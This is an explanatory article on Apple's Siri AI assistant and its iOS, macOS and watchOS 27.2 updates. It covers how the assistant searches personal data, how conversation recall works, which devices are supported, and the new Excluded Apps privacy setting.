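# The Siri AI changes in Apple's iOS 27.2, macOS 27.2 and watchOS 27.2 updates

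## What Siri AI is and what the 27.2 updates changed

Siri AI is Apple's built-in assistant for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple Vision Pro headset. It answers spoken and typed questions, searches the user's own messages and photos, and carries out tasks in apps. It is a rebuilt version of Siri, which Apple has offered since 2011. Siri AI can hold a conversation, so a user can follow up on an answer or put several tasks into one request. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 at its Worldwide Developers Conference and released it as a beta on 14 September, with iOS 27, macOS 27 and the rest of that year's operating systems.

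On 26 October Apple released the 27.2 updates, the first major revision of iOS 27, macOS 27 and watchOS 27. They let Siri AI recall earlier conversations, read more kinds of personal data and answer faster on Apple Watch. A new setting, Excluded Apps, lets users stop Siri AI from accessing the apps they choose. These changes build on a design that Apple described in June.

### What the assistant can do

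Apple (2026) set out four abilities in its June announcement. Apple's iOS 27 release notes, reprinted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*, begin with the same four.

Apple uses the term "personal context understanding" for Siri AI's ability to draw on the user's messages, mail, photos and other apps in its answers. Apple's examples are a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, a hotel confirmation number in an old email, and pictures from a recent trip. MacRumors, a news site about Apple, also lists files and notes, and treats this access to personal data as the main difference between Siri AI and other chatbots. Siri AI can use information from other companies' apps only if the developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's built-in search. Two people with the same phone may therefore get quite different results if one keeps their plans in Apple's apps and the other uses another company's.

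Onscreen awareness lets Siri AI answer questions about what is on the screen. App actions are tasks it carries out inside an app, such as drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos. In one of Apple's examples, a user gets a text about a potluck, asks Siri what to bring, and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. This uses both features, because Siri has to read the text on the screen and then write to a different app.

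The last ability is what Apple calls broad world knowledge. Siri AI looks up current information on the web to answer questions such as where to see the next solar eclipse. This is a standard chatbot feature and doesn't by itself require the user's private data.

Apple also introduced a separate Siri app, where users can reopen an old conversation or start a new one. The app syncs the history through iCloud, so a conversation begun on a Mac can continue on a phone or a watch. A Siri mode in the iPhone's camera answers questions about whatever is in front of the lens. Writing tools can draft a message that matches the user's usual style and punctuation with that recipient.

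### From spoken words to an answer

In the restaurant example, a user asks aloud for the name of a place that a friend mentioned in a message some weeks ago.

To start a request on an iPhone, users say "Hey Siri", press the side button or swipe down from the Dynamic Island, the cut-out at the top of the screen. On an iPad or a Mac, they can also use Spotlight. The system then turns speech into text. Apple says its most advanced on-device model makes dictation more accurate and voices more expressive, so at least part of the speech processing happens locally on devices that can run that model. Apple did not explain in June where Siri's speech recognition runs on older devices.

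The next component, which Apple calls the system orchestrator, gives Siri AI access to two resources that Apple says work entirely on the device. One is the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of the user's content. Apple overhauled it for this release, according to MacRumors. The other is the App Toolbox, which Apple did not define in the announcement. Its name and place in the design suggest a collection of the actions that apps make available. The restaurant question needs only the index, since the task is to find one message among thousands.

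Many requests are too vague to search for as they stand. Someone reading an email, for example, may ask about "this" without saying which email. The Eclectic Light Company, a site about the inner workings of Macs, explained in October that macOS deals with this by giving Siri context that includes text from the active window. A question about one thing on the screen may therefore also give Siri other text from that window.

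A language model then reads the material and writes the answer. Apple uses a family of models called the Apple Foundation Models. Some run on the device, and others run on servers through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for AI requests that the device does not handle. Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute does not store personal data, that neither Apple nor anyone else can access that data, and that outside experts can check both points.

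Apple's promise covers storage and access, but it does not guarantee that personal data never leaves the device. The index stays on the phone, but when a server model handles a request, the phone has to send it whatever part of the index's contents it needs to answer. For example, a server model cannot summarize a friend's message without receiving it.

How often that happens is unclear. Apple gave no rule in June for dividing requests between the device and the servers. A second Apple release from the same day, *WWDC26* (2026), says that some Apple Intelligence features have daily limits "because they rely on powerful server models". In the macOS 27 release notes, which iClarified (2026) reprinted, Apple warned that usage limits may apply to Siri AI too. Together, the two statements imply that some Siri AI requests go to a server.

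After the model produces the restaurant's name, Siri AI speaks it or shows it on the screen, and the user can ask a follow-up question. A request about the eclipse would have needed a web search, and one to put dinner in the calendar would have needed an app action.

TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* reports that Apple built Siri AI in partnership with Google, and that the technology behind Gemini, Google's family of AI models, powers the new Apple Foundation Models. Apple doesn't mention Google in either of the two June releases, so Google's role is harder to establish.

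TechCabal reports that Google contributed technology to models that Apple runs under its own name, rather than that Siri AI passes users' questions to Google. If that account and Apple's privacy promise are both right, the model that reads the friend's message may be based on Gemini, but Google cannot see the message, because "anyone else" in Apple's promise includes Google. The reporting does not distinguish the models on the device from those on the servers, so it is unclear how much of Siri AI's everyday work relies on Google's technology.

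### Which devices can run it

Far more devices can install the version 27 systems than can run Siri AI. iOS 27 works on the iPhone 11 and later models, according to TechCabal's *Here are all the iPhones getting the iOS 27 update* (2026), but Siri AI needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro. Owners of the iPhone 15 and 15 Plus, which Apple introduced alongside the Pro models, can install the update but won't get the Siri AI changes.

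Only some of the qualifying devices can run Apple's most advanced on-device model, which brings the expressive voices and, on the iPhone, iPad and Mac, the improved dictation. The table combines Apple's two June lists, which predate that autumn's iPhones.

| Product | Runs Siri AI | Also runs the most advanced on-device model |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max; iPhone 16 models or later | iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max |
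| iPad | iPad mini with A17 Pro chip; iPads with M1 or later | M4 or later with at least 12GB of memory |
| Mac | MacBook Neo; Macs with M1 or later | M3 or later with at least 12GB of memory |
| Apple Vision Pro | All models | The M5 model |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or 10 or later (Apple's lists differ), Ultra 2 or later, SE 3 | None listed |

Apple's own announcements disagree about which watches are supported. The Siri AI announcement lists Series 10 as the oldest supported model in the main line, while the companion release from the same day lists Series 9. Only the companion release lists the MacBook Neo. Both say the watch must have an iPhone nearby that supports Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI models and the features built on them. The iPhone is required because the assistant on the watch depends on it, as eWeek's *Siri AI Lands in the watchOS 27 Public Beta* noted about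 the July test version.

### The road to 27.2

Apple released the first developer beta of iOS 27.2 on 16 September, two days after the public launch of iOS 27. Its most visible new feature was support for more languages (Christoffel, 2026, *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*). The second beta followed on 21 September (Hall, 2026, *Apple releases second iOS 27.2 developer beta for iPhone*). Apple issued release candidates of iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2 on 19 October, a week after the fourth beta, according to MacRumors. A release candidate is the version a company intends to ship unless testers find a serious fault.

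Apple released the final versions on 26 October, when it updated all its platforms (Washenko, 2026, *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*).

iOS had a 27.1 update, which the Mac developer Michael Tsai covered on his blog on 23 October, when 27.2 had been in testing for five weeks. Apple skipped 27.1 on the Mac, The Eclectic Light Company noted. MacRumors described 27.2 as the update that put the iPhone Duo, one of Apple's new phones, on the same version of iOS as other iPhones.

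A smaller update, 27.2.1, followed on 9 November for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. MacRumors reported that it fixed security flaws, including one in iMessage that could let a remote attacker join a group chat and receive its messages. By 18 November, only a few weeks after 27.2 came out, Apple was testing a beta of macOS 27.3.

### The changes, system by system

Apple publishes separate release notes for its systems. The iPhone notes cover Siri AI improvements, Suggestions in Messages and changes to Photos, according to Levytam (2026) in *iOS 27.2 Release Notes*. Miller (2026) also highlights a revamped Health app in *iOS 27.2 now available*, and MacRumors' *14 New Things Your iPhone Can Do in iOS 27.2* (2026) includes additions to Podcasts, Games and Apple TV.

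Coverage of the watch update has the most complete list of Siri AI changes. *Apple Releases watchOS 27.2 With Siri AI Improvements and Faster Responses* (Levytam, 2026) lists faster replies, conversation recall, broader personal context and five more languages, as does *watchOS 27.2 makes Siri AI faster and smarter on Apple Watch* (Chawake, 2026). For the iPhone, MacRumors leads with recall, which lets a user ask about something Siri said before, such as a restaurant it recommended. *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a summary that names the new languages as French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish.

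Coverage of the Mac is briefer. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases macOS 27.2 Golden Gate With Siri AI and Messages Improvements*, mentions more personal context for Siri AI and suggested actions in Messages. Mendes (2026), in *macOS 27.2 Golden Gate now available, here’s everything new*, adds the five languages. iClarified, the site Levytam writes for, also covered visionOS, the Vision Pro's operating system. In its headline, it announced "Siri AI Updates" and support for SynthID, Google's method of watermarking AI-generated content.

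The table lists the Siri AI changes that these outlets drew from the release. The third column marks the changes they reported for only some systems.

| System | Siri AI changes in 27.2 | Reported for some systems only | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS and iPadOS | Conversation recall, more personal data, five more languages | Recall (also on watchOS) | MacRumors, Tsai |
| macOS | More personal context, five more languages | None | Levytam, Mendes |
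| watchOS | Faster replies, conversation recall, broader personal context, five more languages | Faster replies (watchOS alone); recall (also on iOS) | Levytam, Chawake |
| visionOS | Siri AI updates, not itemized | Unclear | Levytam |

Faster replies are the clearest example of a change to only one system. It is less clear whether recall is also limited to one. Levytam and Mendes do not mention it in their summaries of the Mac update, but summaries of a line or two leave things out, and the Siri app had been syncing conversations to the Mac since September. The gap in the table is therefore weak evidence that Macs lack recall. The table omits Excluded Apps because it is a privacy control that also applies to Search and suggestions.

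Release notes are good evidence that Apple shipped a feature, and usually of which devices get it, but not of how well it works, since Apple writes them to describe its own product. Apple does sometimes publish measurements. In June it claimed that apps launch up to 30 percent faster under the new systems, and a footnote said it had tested this on an iPhone 11 Pro Max in April and May 2026 against iOS 26.4.2. It offered nothing comparable for Siri AI. It promised "a major boost in accuracy" in dictation without giving a figure, and the footnote to that claim lists only the devices that support it.

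Evidence about quality has to come from people who use the assistant. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026), published on 17 September, describes a test in which the technology journalist David Pogue put 125 requests to Siri AI during launch week. eWeek reported that testers of the July beta on Apple Watch had earlier run into slow responses and incomplete answers. Both tests predate 27.2, so they can serve as a baseline but cannot show whether the update improved Siri AI.

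## Recalling past conversations

With conversation recall, users can ask Siri AI about something it told them before. MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Features* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant. People often call this "memory," but they also use that word for Siri AI's ability to follow a single conversation and to keep a history that the user can reopen. Siri AI could already do both in September.

### What "memory" can mean

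A language model retains nothing between requests, so the software around it sends the earlier questions and answers along with each new question. If a user asks for Thai restaurants nearby and then asks "which of those is open on Monday?", the model can interpret "those" because the second request includes the list of restaurants.

Siri AI had this ability at launch. *Siri AI Is Finally Here With iOS 27* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists it among the main features of the September release. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Siri shows contextual and “Siri AI” behaviour independently of Apple Intelligence activation*, a tester describes Siri keeping track of the previous request's subject in follow-up questions, even when Apple Intelligence was not fully enabled. This is one person's experience with a beta, but it suggests that Siri may not need all of Siri AI's other features to follow a conversation.

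The Siri app saves past conversations, but to return to one, the user has to remember that it took place, find it and open it. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* describes a search button for old conversations, a choice between a list and a grid of cards, and a press-and-hold menu for pinning, renaming or deleting them.

With conversation recall, the user mentions an old conversation in a new one, and Siri AI looks for it. This saves a few taps at most for someone who only wants to reread an answer. It should help more when the old answer is part of a new task, such as checking whether a restaurant from last week's conversation has a table on Friday.

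MacRumors describes recall as a way to ask Siri about earlier conversations. That doesn't necessarily mean Siri will use details from those conversations without being reminded, as many people expect from an assistant with a memory. For example, a user who mentioned in August that they were vegetarian might still have to tell Siri in October to leave out steakhouses.

### The restaurant example, step by step

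Suppose Siri recommended three restaurants last Tuesday, and today the user asks in a new conversation, "What was the Thai place you suggested last week?" The table lists the steps the software must take to answer and how well established each step is.

| Step | What happens in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Save | The system keeps Tuesday's question and answer | Apple describes a saved history |
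| Recognize | The system works out that the question is about an old conversation | Inferred |
| Find | It searches the saved conversations for a restaurant recommendation from last week | Inferred |
| Supply | It adds the matching passage to today's request | Inferred |
| Answer | The model reads the passage and names the restaurant | MacRumors reports the result |

Apple (2026) announced in June that users could revisit past conversations in the Siri app, which means the conversations are saved. The other steps are inferred from how language models work. A model that keeps nothing between requests can name last week's restaurant only if the new request includes the name.

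Recognizing a question about a past conversation is harder than it looks. "What was that Thai place my friend suggested?" is worded almost the same as a question about Siri's own suggestion, but the answer is in the user's messages. If the system wrongly searches the web for a place Siri suggested, it may return a good Thai restaurant that Siri never recommended. The user might not notice, because they had forgotten the name.

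MacRumors reported in June that Siri searches mail, messages and photos using a "semantic index", which finds content by its meaning rather than by exact words. Apple could index conversations the same way, so that "Thai place" would match an answer containing only the restaurant's name and the words "green curry".

Siri could also save short notes instead of searching full transcripts. After Tuesday's conversation, the system might record only that the user wanted Thai food and that Siri suggested a certain restaurant. Notes are quicker to search and take up less space in the next request, but they leave out detail, such as why Siri recommended the restaurant. Either design would let Siri answer the restaurant question correctly, so one correct answer doesn't show which one Apple uses.

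Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute stores no personal data. If so, its servers can't keep a conversation until the user asks about it later, so the saved copy must be on the device or in iCloud.

Siri's old answers are also weaker evidence than the user's messages. A friend's message reliably records what the friend wrote, while an old answer reliably records only what Siri told the user, which may have been wrong. If Siri gave the wrong opening hours last week, it will repeat them even if it recalls the conversation perfectly.

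### How long Siri keeps a conversation

In May, before Apple announced Siri AI, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that the new Siri app would let users delete old chats automatically. According to MacRumors, Gurman presented this as part of Apple's plan to emphasize privacy in marketing its AI.

Engadget found the control in the summer betas under Settings > Siri > Keep Conversations, with options of 30 days, one year or forever. Tom's Guide's *Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything you ask*, published on 23 July, explains how to change the setting from Forever to a shorter period so that the system deletes older conversations automatically. Forever therefore seems to have been the default. Both guides describe beta versions, and Apple could have changed the options or the default before September.

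In iOS 27, this setting determined how much of their conversation history users kept. Since 27.2, it probably also limits how far back Siri AI can recall. With a 30-day limit, Siri AI could recall a restaurant from last week in a new conversation, but not one from a summer trip. Someone who chose a short period in September to keep the app tidy may now want a longer one, and someone who left it on Forever may be letting Siri AI draw on more past conversations than they realize.

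Engadget reports that Siri doesn't save short commands such as "set a timer" and "play a song" to its history. If recall depends on the history, Siri AI couldn't find these commands, whatever the retention setting.

### Deleting and syncing

Users can also delete conversations by hand. MacRumors reported that the second iOS 27 beta added a way to select several at once. iPhone Life's *Siri App* warns that the app doesn't ask for confirmation and has no folder of recently deleted conversations. An accidental deletion could therefore be permanent, whereas Photos keeps deleted pictures recoverable for up to 30 days.

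It is unclear whether deleting a conversation also stops Siri AI from recalling it. The guides to deletion date from the betas, before recall existed. If Siri AI searches the full transcripts, deleting the transcript should be enough, but if it uses notes or an index, Apple would have to delete those too.

Even if Apple clears everything connected to the original conversation, deleting it would leave behind any details Siri AI has repeated in later ones. When Siri AI recalls the Thai restaurant from Tuesday's conversation, the name appears in today's conversation, which is also saved in the history. To remove a sensitive subject completely, a user may have to find and delete every later conversation in which it came up.

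A user can test whether Siri still has access to deleted conversations by using an invented detail, such as the name of an imaginary boat. They tell Siri the name, ask for it in a new conversation to confirm that recall works, then delete both conversations and ask again. If Siri still gives the name, a copy has survived somewhere, but if it doesn't, a copy may still exist that the search failed to find. An invented name works better than the name of a real restaurant because Siri can't find it on the web or recommend it again by chance.

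Apple said in June that the Siri app uses iCloud to "privately sync" conversations, and Engadget reported that syncing is on by default for every device signed in to the same account. If recall searches the synced history, someone should be able to get a recommendation on a Mac and ask about it later on a phone. Conversations can also show up on a shared family iPad that is signed in to one person's account.

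The word "privately" does not make clear whether Apple could read the synced copy. Apple protects some iCloud data with end-to-end encryption, so only the user's own devices can unlock it. For other iCloud data, Apple holds the keys, so it could read the data, though strangers still could not.

### How well it works

Hands-on evidence about recall is scarce. MacRumors explains what the feature is for but doesn't report a test with the questions asked and the responses received.

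Techlicious tested a related ability in the July beta. When the reviewer asked when a contact had last called, Siri said there was no record of a call, although the contact had called several times in recent weeks. Siri also found no completed reminders about calling an accountant, although several were stored on the phone. The reviewer called Siri's memory of personal information "shallow right now" and expected it to improve.

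The test covered calls and reminders, and took place three months before 27.2, so it can't show whether Siri AI can recall conversations today. But Siri AI said the call had never happened when it had only failed to find it. If it makes the same mistake with conversations, a user could wrongly believe that Siri never recommended a restaurant. A user who thinks to check can do so in the Siri app.

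A useful test of recall would include conversations that are easy to confuse. Recalling last week's only restaurant recommendation is fairly simple, but it is harder if the user asked for restaurants in two cities that week, or turned down the first suggestion and accepted the second.

### Memory in other assistants

Recall closes part of the gap between Siri AI and competing assistants, which had similar features first. OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats in April 2025, and Google and Anthropic added similar features to Gemini and Claude later that year. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a review from September, Viticci (2026) named memory among the features that experienced users already knew from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and wrote that Siri AI had very little in common with those assistants.

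At launch, ChatGPT drew on old chats and also kept a list of saved facts, which users could read and delete. Gemini's recall feature was on by default. Claude wrote a summary of what it had learned, which users could read and edit. The companies may have changed these features since 2025.

Siri AI users can read the actual conversations, which are a more complete record than a summary but less convenient to correct. Someone who has moved house can fix a single line in a summary, but the old address could be in dozens of transcripts.

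Apple also has less need than its rivals to remember past conversations. The Next Web wrote before the launch that competing chatbots rely heavily on conversation histories. A chatbot without access to a user's mail or calendar learns about them mainly from what they type into it. Siri AI can look up a flight in the user's mail, even if the user has never mentioned it to Siri. Viticci describes this access to personal data as "a built-in knowledge graph about you" and counts it among the advantages no other company can match.

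The Next Web also contrasted Apple's automatic deletion with rivals' private chat modes, which users have to turn on themselves. The contrast is weaker if Keep Conversations was still set to Forever by default in the finished version, because Apple's users would then have to turn on automatic deletion too. Private chat modes also keep a conversation out of the history altogether, while automatic deletion removes it weeks or months later.

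Apple may be working on something closer to the memory that other assistants have. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Developing Siri AI 'Memory Graph' for Personal Context*, reported on 7 November that code points to a memory system covering relationships, routines and health, with key parts unfinished. Such a system could hold facts about a person, such as who their sister is or when they usually exercise, rather than a record of their conversations with Siri. Deletion would also matter more, since a fact gathered from several conversations could remain after any one of them was deleted. The code shows that Apple has worked on the feature, but Apple may not release it.

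## Drawing on more personal data

Besides recalling what it has told a user in past conversations, Siri AI can search more of the user's data after the 27.2 updates. *watchOS 27.2 available now for Apple Watch, here’s what’s new* (Christoffel, 2026) quotes Apple's watch release notes, which list photos attached in Messages, the attendees of Calendar events, voicemails, and "better results from Safari history and Reading List from your phone". Apple introduces the list with "including", so there may be other new sources.

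Siri AI could already search some of these apps before 27.2, including Messages and Calendar on the Mac, according to iGeeksBlog. For those two apps, the update therefore adds parts of an item that Siri AI had missed, such as the picture in a message or the guest list of an event.

### What each source adds

The questions in this table are invented, but they fit Apple's descriptions.

| Source | Question | Data Siri AI needs |
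|---|---|---|
| Photos attached in Messages | "What's the door code in the picture Leo sent me?" | The photo, any text in it, the sender |
| Calendar attendees | "When did I last have a meeting with Priya?" | The guest lists and dates of past events |
| Voicemails | "What time did the dentist's office tell me to come in?" | The words of the voicemail, the caller, the date |
| Safari history | "Which site did I use to look at desks on Sunday?" | Page titles, web addresses, times of visits |
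| Reading List | "Find the article about sourdough I saved last month" | The saved pages and the dates the user saved them |

A photo received in Messages isn't added to the recipient's photo library unless they save it. In September, Siri AI could search message text and the photo library, but it apparently couldn't search pictures that existed only in a conversation. People often send practical information this way, such as a screenshot of a booking or a photo of a parking sign.

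Attendee names help Siri AI most when an event's title is uninformative. If Priya accepted an invitation to "Catch-up", her name appears only in the guest list. If someone types "Lunch with Priya" into their own calendar without inviting her, the event has no attendees, but Siri AI can find her name in the title.

Siri AI needs a transcript to search a voicemail. iPhones already transcribe many voicemails, so Apple's simplest option would be to search those transcripts. Speech recognition has the most trouble with names, addresses and numbers, which are also what people usually want from a voicemail.

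The Safari item is the vaguest. "Better results" implies that Siri AI could already search the history and Reading List in some form, but it could mean that Siri AI now finds more pages or that it ranks them better. A browser history normally records a page's title, address and time of visit rather than its text, so Siri AI may find the page about desks but have to reopen it to answer a question about the price. Pages opened in Private Browsing don't enter the history.

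### Differences between iPhone, Mac and watch

For the iPhone, TechRadar's *7 of the biggest iOS 27.2 upgrades*, published the day after the release, lists voicemails, photos attached to messages and calendar attendees as examples. Because these are only examples, the absence of Safari is weak evidence that the iPhone lacks that improvement. Apple's phrase "from your phone" suggests that the iPhone has it, since the watch has no Safari app of its own and depends on the phone for this data. It would be odd if a watch could search the phone's history better than the phone can.

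For the Mac, Levytam reports only that Siri AI "gains more personal context". Messages, Calendar and Safari all run on Macs, and Apple added voicemail in 2025 with a Phone app. All the new sources could work there, but Levytam doesn't say whether they do. A Mac owner can find out by asking the same question on an iPhone and the Mac, as long as the relevant messages and events have synced to the Mac.

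### How Siri AI finds an item

Apps have to supply content to the Spotlight index before Siri AI can find it. An entry for a message might contain its text, date and sender. Photos and recordings need more preparation, because a search can't compare the words of a question with raw pixels or sound. Software has to transcribe recordings such as voicemails, read any text in photos, and work out what else the photos show.

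When the user asks a question, the system searches the index by meaning. The usual way to do this is with an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The model's training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The system makes a vector *q* for the question and compares it with the vector *d* of each entry, often using cosine similarity:

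similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only their direction matters. A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they are largely unrelated. "Where's my parcel?" should therefore score well against "Your order is out for delivery", although they share no words. Apple may use a different formula, but any search by meaning needs a measure of this kind.

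Searching by exact words is still useful for terms with little or no meaning for an embedding model to capture, such as an unusual surname or a booking reference like QX7R2M. Search systems often run both exact-word and embedding searches and merge the results.

The system then sends the best matches to the language model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and longer inputs take more time, so the system has to leave out most of the index. Ranking is important because even a capable model can't use the right voicemail if it ranks thirtieth and the system sends only ten items.

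Ordinary searches also use the index. Apple promises "more relevant and comprehensive results in Spotlight, Photos, and Mail" in its iOS 27 release notes, as reprinted by 9to5Mac. When Siri AI gives a wrong answer, users can do a rough check by searching for the item in Spotlight. If it appears, the problem is probably in how Siri AI searched or how the model used the results. If it doesn't, the item may never have been indexed.

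### Third-party apps and the Gmail problem

To meet Apple's condition that third-party apps connect to Spotlight, developers use Core Spotlight, a set of programming tools Apple has offered since 2015.

The app creates a "searchable item" for each thing people should be able to find, such as a note or a recipe. It gives the item an identifier and attributes, which can include a title, a description, dates and the names of people. It then adds the item to the index. If the user edits or deletes the recipe, the app has to update or remove the item. The identifier lets the system open the app at the right recipe when someone taps the search result.

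The developer therefore decides how much Siri AI can find. An email app could supply the full text of every message, only the subject lines, or nothing. It can't easily supply messages it hasn't downloaded, which limits apps that keep most of their content on a server. Items expire after a month unless the developer sets a different date, so Siri AI could miss older content even in an app that supplies its data.

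Some developers have reasons not to take part. A secure messaging app may not want copies of its messages in an index outside its control, and a company with its own assistant may want people to use that instead.

Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, written before the September release, reported that Siri AI found delivery messages and updates only when the reviewer used Apple's Mail. The reviewer mainly used Gmail for email and hoped that support for third-party apps would improve.

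This fits Apple's condition about Spotlight, but it doesn't show why Gmail failed. Google might not have supplied the messages to the index, or the beta might have had a fault. The result also concerns the Gmail app rather than Gmail accounts. Someone can add a Gmail account to Apple's Mail, which then downloads the same messages and can supply them to Spotlight. They can keep using the Gmail app for email, though the downloaded messages take up some storage and they may get a second set of notifications.

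Lovejoy (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*, that Siri AI could get information from some third-party apps in the third developer beta of iOS 27. The only examples so far were electric car apps, from which it could read the remaining battery charge. Two users got this to work, but one of Lovejoy's colleagues tried it with his own car and failed.

Battery charge is an unusual test of personal context because it changes constantly. A week-old index entry for a charge level would be useless, whereas one for an email would still be correct. Siri AI may have fetched the current figure from the car app instead of searching the index. If so, the July result is weak evidence that Siri AI can search a third-party app's stored messages or documents.

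Both reports predate 27.2. Apple lists no third-party apps among the update's sources, so Gmail users have no particular reason to expect a change from it. Google could improve matters at any time by updating its own app.

### Why new content can take days to appear

A new message is quick to index, but ten years of messages and photos take much longer, especially if software has to analyze every picture. Doing it all at once would drain the battery and make the phone hot, so the system spreads the work out and does much of it in the background, when the phone is idle or charging. Indexing may take longer for someone who uses their phone all day and charges it briefly than for someone who leaves it plugged in overnight.

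A new phone restored from iCloud has a further delay, because it can't index photos and messages until they download, which can take hours or days.

Apple began some of this work before iOS 27. Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates* says that iOS 26.6 "optimizes the Spotlight index to prepare for iOS 27". Phones that ran 26.6 for a while may therefore have had less of the work left in September, while any that skipped it would have had to do that part after installing iOS 27.

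The 27.2 updates probably created another backlog, because years of photos in Messages may have needed indexing before Siri AI could search them. If so, a question about an old photo could fail on the day of the update and work a week later with no change to the software, and a test from the first day or two would underrate the feature.

### A question that needs three sources

Suppose a user is renovating a kitchen and asks, "Which tile did the contractor from Thursday's meeting tell me to buy?" The answer is spread over three items:

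- A Calendar event on Thursday, called "Kitchen", has one attendee apart from the user, Dana Ortiz.
- In a voicemail from Friday, Dana says, "Go with the second one in the picture I texted you."
- The picture in Messages shows two boxes of tiles, and the label on the second reads "Slate Grey".

The user doesn't mention Dana's name and the voicemail doesn't mention tiles, so a single search using the question's words would probably miss at least one of the items. Siri AI would do better to search in stages. It could find Thursday's meeting, get Dana's name from the guest list, and then look for voicemails from Dana. Since the voicemail refers to a picture, Siri AI could next look for photos in the messages Dana sent before Friday's call. The model could then read the label and answer "Slate Grey".

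Before 27.2, this would have failed at the first stage, because the contractor's name is only in the guest list. Even if the user had supplied the name, Siri AI could not have accessed the voicemail or the photo. It can now access all three sources, but it may still not complete the whole chain, because it also has to determine that it needs a second and a third search.

An error at any stage can spoil the answer. If the phone hasn't indexed the photo yet, Siri AI can find the instruction to buy "the second one" but can't tell which tile that is. Ideally, it would say so rather than pick a tile from a different picture, since the user might not notice the mistake until the tiles were delivered.

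Matching people across apps is hard because each app identifies them differently. A calendar invitation usually goes to an email address, a voicemail comes from a phone number, and a message can come from either. The obvious way to connect these identifiers is through Dana's entry in Contacts. If that entry has her mobile number but not her work email, the attendee of Thursday's meeting and the caller on Friday look like two people. If the user knows two Danas, Siri AI may search the wrong one's voicemails. Adding the missing address to a contact is one of the few ways users can improve the results themselves.

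Siri AI also can't complete the request if one step depends on an app that supplies nothing to Spotlight. If Dana had sent the picture through a messaging app like that, Siri AI couldn't have found it. The same would happen if the user had blocked the app with the Excluded Apps setting.

Siri can also fail when the data is in Apple's own apps. The searches that failed in Techlicious's July test, before 27.2, each needed only one kind of data. The tile question needs three, which gives Siri more chances to fail. If each stage worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all three would work about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729).

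Siri AI can return bad information even when its search works perfectly. Anyone who has the user's number can leave a voicemail, including a scammer who pretends to be from a bank. If the user asks whether the bank has called, Siri AI could find that voicemail and summarize it accurately. The user may be much less likely to notice that the caller is suspicious from a one-line summary than from the recording.

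## Excluded Apps and other privacy controls

The update that let Siri AI search voicemails and photos in messages also gave users a simple way to keep it out of apps they choose. At the September launch, users had to change several settings for each app, but Siri AI could still read whatever the app showed on the screen.

### The September settings

Four days after the launch, Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, warned of "a slew of privacy complications". Klosowski writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Apple had merged Siri with Spotlight, so swiping down to look for an app or a contact also opened Siri. Siri AI also searched Apple's own apps by default, including Notes and Messages, according to EFF's *Hey Siri, How Do I Limit AI Data Access?* (2026).

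The main way to limit Siri AI's access to app content was to turn off Show Content in Search for each app, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), an article on a privacy news site that draws on EFF's posts. Siri AI finds stored items through the Spotlight index, so hiding an app's content from search should also hide it from Siri AI. But users can't search for the content either, so someone who hid their notes this way would have to open the Notes app to look for one.

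Turning off Show Content in Search did not affect onscreen awareness, which neither users nor developers could block, according to EFF. Onscreen awareness works from the display, so Siri AI could read even a banking app that supplied nothing to the index once the user opened the app and asked about the screen. The only way to prevent this completely was to switch from Siri AI back to the older Siri Classic, which meant losing the new features in every app.

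Earlier in the year, EFF had used its Encrypt It Already campaign to ask for something simpler, a clear setting to keep a phone's built-in AI out of particular apps. It accepted that users would lose some features. On 28 October, two days after the 27.2 updates came out, Klosowski (2026) wrote in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that Apple had met this request.

### What Excluded Apps blocks

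On an iPhone, the list is under Settings > Siri > Excluded Apps. To add to it, users tap Add Apps, select the apps and tap the checkmark, according to *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access* (Kasiya, 2026). Deleting an app from the list restores Siri's access to it. The iPad has the same setting, and on a Mac it is in System Settings. It is unclear whether the list syncs between devices, so anyone with several should check each one.

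EFF gives two examples of what users lose by excluding an app. If they exclude Messages, Siri AI can no longer read messages to them or send replies, which could matter to someone who answers messages while driving. If they exclude Signal, an encrypted messaging app, they can't ask Siri AI to pick out information from a Signal chat on the screen.

EFF takes these lost features as a sign that the setting works. They show that Siri AI stops using the app's content in its answers, but not whether the system deletes the entries the app has already supplied to the Spotlight index or keeps them and stops Siri AI from reading them.

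Claims about the setting differ in how well established they are.

| Claim | Made by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access | Apple | Its release notes |
| Siri AI can't read or answer messages if the user excludes Messages | EFF | Its account of the setting |
| Onscreen awareness stops working in excluded apps | EFF | Its account of the setting |
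| Excluded content doesn't leave the device with a Siri request | *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* | Inference from EFF's account |

Apple doesn't explain in its release notes what Siri can still do with an excluded app. EFF explains some of this, and its account of onscreen awareness matters most because nobody could block that access in September. Kasiya is less clear on this point. After listing features that may stop working, such as drafting an email in Mail, Kasiya adds that "you may be able to ask Siri questions about what is on the screen". This could be another example of a lost feature or mean that onscreen awareness still works. EFF's version is more specific, and users can check it in a few seconds by opening an excluded app and asking Siri AI about the screen.

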